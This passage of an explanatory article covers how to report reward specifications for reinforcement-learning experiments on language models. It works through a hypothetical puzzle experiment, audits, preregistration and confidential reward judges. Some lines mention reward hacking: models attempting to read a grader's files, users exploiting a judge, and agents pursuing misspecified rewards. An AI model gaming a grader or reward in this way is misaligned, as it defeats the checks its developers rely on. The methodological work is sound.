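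Small models make it affordable to run more arms. One of Prime Intellect's runs took 30 minutes and cost $0.64. But Prime Intellect's results did not always carry over to a slightly larger model. With 1 billion parameters, the hidden word took off after 51 updates when the prompt allowed the model to optimise for any scoring pattern, and after 64 without that prompt. With 3 billion parameters, the word took off after 66 updates without the prompt, but had not taken off after 100 with it. The puzzle team can use a small model to debug its placebo and positive control, but it should run the correctness-only arm on the model that its claim is about.

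## Reporting the full reward specification

To judge whether self-correction was built into the puzzle reward, a reader has to retrace the team's checks, from the formula to the control runs. For that, the reader needs the reward as the training code computed it and an account of how the team arrived at it. The table is a template for this specification, filled in for the puzzle experiment.

| Item | Puzzle experiment |
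|---|---|
| Base reward | 1 if the last answer given is right, otherwise 0; depends only on the final answer |
| Shaping term | Thoroughness, 0 to 1, from a named version of the judge model; depends on all of the reasoning |
| Judge's prompt | "Rate from 0 to 1 how thorough the reasoning is. A thorough solver considers alternatives and checks its work." |
| Weights and schedules | Correctness 1, thoroughness 0.2, constant for all 1,000 updates |
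| Clipping and limits | No cap on the total reward; a response without an answer by 4,000 tokens counts as wrong |
| Normalisation | GRPO in groups of eight, dividing by the group's standard deviation |
| KL coefficient | 0.05; the reference is the starting policy throughout |
| Data filters | The code drops groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and replaces them with mixed groups |
| Reused outputs | The starting policy's training data include no transcripts from runs with this judge |
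| Rejected versions | Four earlier judge prompts, with the reason for dropping each and its rate of self-correction |
| Trait detector | A classifier that flags any return to an earlier step; it missed 2 of 20 self-corrections in a hand-labelled sample |
| Audit before training | 4,800 responses to 300 puzzles, 192 with self-correction; these score 0.40 (±0.03) higher for thoroughness and are right 5 points (±7) more often |
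| Control runs | Four per version: 12% self-correction with correctness only, 16% with shuffled scores, 37% with the full reward |

Leaving out the line on data filters can change a reader's verdict, because the reader may assume that the code keeps every group. The judge gives self-correcting responses a bonus of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. In a group with four right and four wrong answers, dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.5 makes this 0.16 of extra advantage, and the 5-point difference in accuracy adds another 0.10. In a group of eight right answers, two of them with self-corrections, the bonus is worth 2.31 of extra advantage and accuracy adds nothing.

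Suppose 40% of the groups contain only correct answers and the rest are evenly split between correct and incorrect ones. The code drops the all-correct groups, so the averages are 0.16 from the judge and 0.10 from correctness, and the judge's share of the incentive is 62%. A reader who didn't know about the filter would include every group, get averages of 1.02 and 0.06, and attribute about 94% of the incentive to the judge. The exact wording of the filter's description matters too, because a filter that dropped only groups with equal total rewards would drop hardly any. The judge's scores usually differ even when the answers tie on correctness.

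### What published papers have left out

Knox and colleagues found few complete specifications in their survey of research on self-driving cars. Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly used shaping and another 2 arguably did. They examined ten papers closely, including eight of the 13. None of those eight separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping could change the best policy. Only two of the eight acknowledged using shaping.

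One of the two, by Jaritz and colleagues, also reported that its simulated racing cars did not take the best path, partly because the reward drew them towards the centre of the track. Readers of that paper can trace the cars' habit to the reward, while readers of the six papers that did not acknowledge any shaping would have had to notice it for themselves.

Only one of the ten papers fully described the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. Knox and colleagues had to write to the other nine teams for the missing details. Eight of the ten teams also explained how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had tuned them by trial and error.

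These counts come from one field, and Knox and colleagues chose the ten papers arbitrarily and call their classification of shaping subjective. They suspect that incomplete descriptions correlate with flawed rewards, but did not test this. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also covers driving, found that reward terms were often poorly formulated and lacked standardisation. In work on language models, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that none of 30 published works on removing a bias from a reward reported enough evidence to certify success.

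A useful disclosure can be short. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes a model trained for research questions, names two auxiliary reward terms, one for citations and one for format. To test the citation term, the developers continued training from step 650 to step 1,300 with and without it. The average benchmark score was 60.6 with the term and 61.2 without it, so the term did not drive the later gains. They also report that the format score reached its maximum early and contributed little after that. The comparison would not settle whether the citation term changes how often the model cites sources, because the term could already have had that effect before step 650.

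### How trial and error builds in a trait

Suppose the puzzle team writes five judge prompts, trains briefly with each, and keeps the one whose transcripts look most careful. Self-correction looks careful, so the team will tend to keep a prompt that rewards it, even if nobody intends to. If the prompts' effects on self-correction vary with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and the team's impressions have a correlation of 0.5 with those effects, the chosen prompt will on average produce

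0.5 × 6 × 1.16 ≈ 3.5 percentage points

more self-correction than a typical one. The factor 1.16 is the expected maximum of five draws from a standard normal distribution. With 20 prompts it would be 1.87, and the excess would grow to 5.6 points. This is best-of-N selection applied to rewards instead of responses.

Choosing the prompt by accuracy has the same effect if prompts that reward checking also raise accuracy in a short run. Repeating the chosen version with new seeds would show whether its trial result was luck, but it wouldn't remove a preference that comes from the prompt's wording.

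Knox and colleagues consider trial and error appropriate for a separately defined shaping term, because the term is part of the method for solving the task, not part of the task itself. That is reasonable if the team only wants a model that solves puzzles, but it doesn't help a team that wants to explain why the model corrects itself, since the explanation depends on the term the team tuned.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of tuning in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Of the 24 experienced practitioners they surveyed, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They also asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to design a reward for a small grid world. The agent had to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and the food and water were in different corners.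 Participants chose a reward for each combination of hunger and thirst, along with the algorithm and its settings.

Participants tried an average of 4.1 reward functions each. Every available algorithm could learn from a simple reward for not being hungry, but 97% of participants added shaping. 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least some layouts. One participant gave 0.3 points for every step spent hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that quenching thirst mattered more than eating. The best policy under that reward was to stay at the water and drink indefinitely. A study of how much the trained agent drank would have measured the effect of the reward, even though the participant wanted the agent to eat.

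Participants also fitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Booth and colleagues checked 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. Fifteen had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment with 5,196 reward functions, changing the discount factor or the learning rate almost completely reshuffled their ranking. The rank correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

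This affects control runs as well. If the puzzle team tuned its learning rate with the judge in place, the correctness-only run uses a setting chosen for a different reward. Self-correction might then be lower in that run partly because the model learned badly. Booth and colleagues raise the same concern about ablations in general. The specification should therefore include how much the team tuned each version.

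The study used one small environment and hour-long sessions, and nearly all participants were students, so its percentages may not apply to professional teams training language models. Still, designers who could choose only four numbers often rewarded something they did not intend, and writing a judge's prompt allows far more ways to make that mistake.

Reporting rejected versions lets readers look for such selection. If self-correction rose by 5, 8, 9 and 11 points in the discarded trial runs and by 24 in the chosen one, the choice of prompt clearly mattered. A team that didn't measure self-correction in the early runs can still do so later if it kept the transcripts. *What Broke & Why* recommends logging every full response with the score from each reward component and flags for notable behaviours, so that developers can answer new questions about old runs without more training.

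### Existing templates and conference rules

In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues proposed a six-part document that developers would update throughout a system's life. It covers basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people affected, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. They filled it in for several systems, including Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot and DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero.

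Several of its questions would help the puzzle team's readers. Developers have to explain how they scaled the reward terms against one another, whether they filtered or discarded data, and which implementation tricks had a surprisingly large effect. They also report any measure they used for tuning but left out of the reward, which for the puzzle team would be how careful the transcripts looked. A changelog records each later revision and the reason for it.

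Gilbert and colleagues designed the document mainly to track the social effects of deployed systems. It has no entry for whether the reward favours a trait that the developers present as a finding, so the team would have to add its audit and control runs. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, proposes a card that could supplement the document. The card lists each claim with the quantity being estimated, the source of the evidence and a test that could refute the claim. Zhang wrote it for research on which steps of a response earned the reward, but it also suits the puzzle experiment. The claim would be that the puzzles teach self-correction, the quantity would be how much self-correction rises when only correctness is rewarded, and finding no rise would refute the claim.

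Conference rules are less specific. NeurIPS (2026), a major machine-learning conference, requires a checklist with every paper and enough information to reproduce the results, and it encourages teams to submit their training code. One checklist question asks whether the paper gives all the training details needed to understand the results, such as hyperparameters and "how they were chosen", but it doesn't mention rewards. *Focal Reward* (2026) uses the checklist well by directing readers to the reward equations and prompt templates in its answer on reproducibility. *DyJR* (2026) honestly answers "No" to the question about training details because it leaves some settings of secondary experiments undocumented.

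The *Reproducibility* guidelines of IJCAI, another large AI conference, call for the number and range of values tried for each hyperparameter and the criterion for choosing the final one. Reporting these would reveal that the puzzle team had tried other weights on thoroughness, but a team could easily decide that rewording the judge's prompt five times doesn't count as trying hyperparameter values.

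An audit result should also be reported with its sample and method. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports audits every one to three days during training, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions in 147 environments. It lists what the developers searched for, such as attempts to read the grader's files, and reports that they confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it. These details let a reader estimate how rare a problem would have to be for the audits to miss it.

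### Fixing the audit in advance

The audit's result can depend on choices such as which detector to use and which puzzles to sample. Suppose each of five plausible detectors has a 20% chance of passing a shaping term that should fail. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Detectors applied to the same responses tend to make similar errors, so the true chance would be lower, but a team that can choose its detector after seeing the results is still more likely to get a pass than one that chooses beforehand.

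The team can prevent this by depositing a dated plan in a public registry before scoring any responses. In the plan, the team specifies the sample, the detector, the statistic, the threshold and the claim it will make for each possible result. The team can still explore the data later, as Wang and colleagues did when they investigated why their rent forecasts reversed, and readers will know which explanations came after the results.

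The threshold should apply to the whole confidence interval. If the rule required only that the measured effect not differ significantly from zero, the easiest way to pass would be to collect very little data. Suppose the plan allows the judge to add at most 0.2 to the average advantage of a self-correcting response, and requires the entire 95% interval to be below this limit. If the added advantage varies between responses with a standard deviation of about 1, then 192 self-correcting responses give a margin of error of 0.14, and a measured effect of up to 0.06 passes. With 48 responses, the margin is 0.28, so the term fails even if its measured effect is zero.

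A plan can't undo choices that the team made before registering it. If the team had already picked the judge prompt that gave the most careful-looking transcripts, the plan would not reveal the other four prompts. Registering early also doesn't improve a poor detector. A search for "wait" will miss a model that writes "hold on", no matter when the team chose the search term. A team could also register several plans and publish only the one that worked, unless the registry makes all of them visible. The team can still set loose thresholds, but readers can at least see them and disagree.

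### When the reward is confidential

Companies may object that they cannot publish their reward models or judge prompts because competitors could copy them and users might find the judge easier to exploit. The IJCAI guidelines let a paper earn the top score for reproducibility without releasing its code if it gives a good reason, such as the code being proprietary, and describes the key details well enough. But a judge's prompt is hard to describe adequately without printing it. In the puzzle experiment, a summary such as "the judge rates the quality of reasoning" would leave out the phrase "checks its work", which readers most need to see.

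The puzzle team can support much of its claim while keeping the judge private, because the correctness-only run doesn't use the judge. A company could publish that run in full, including the program that checks the answers, but it would have to disclose whether the starting policy had learned from transcripts that the judge helped to produce.

To support a claim about the full reward, the company could release the judge's scores on a public set of responses. With 300 pairs that differ only in whether they contain a check, anyone could calculate the judge's preference and try another detector. OpenAI released less about its models' goblin references, only the share of datasets in which the reward favoured goblin words, but even that made the reward a credible cause. A public set can reveal the judge's preferences only for the traits it contains, and the company chooses what goes into it. Readers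 also can't confirm that the scores came from the version of the judge used in training.

Letting outsiders submit their own responses for scoring would solve the selection problem. The NeurIPS checklist guidance, as reprinted in *Focal Reward*, lists access to a hosted model as one way to make results reproducible, and a hosted judge could serve the same purpose. The company would probably want to limit queries, since a competitor with enough scores could train an imitation of the judge.

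An outside auditor could examine the training code, the logs and the rejected prompts under a confidentiality agreement, and confirm that the published scores came from the right version of the judge. Readers couldn't learn about the rejected prompts or the reuse of old transcripts from public scores or a hosted judge, so an auditor is most useful in disputes about the experiment's history. Readers then have to trust the auditor, whom the company may have chosen and paid. The auditor should report what the company allowed them to see and which sample and detector they used for each test.

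The easiest remedy is to narrow the claim. The company could write that training on puzzles with a reward that included an undisclosed style score raised self-correction from 4% to 37%. This is accurate however the judge works, but it is of little use to other researchers, because they cannot tell which part of the reward to reproduce.
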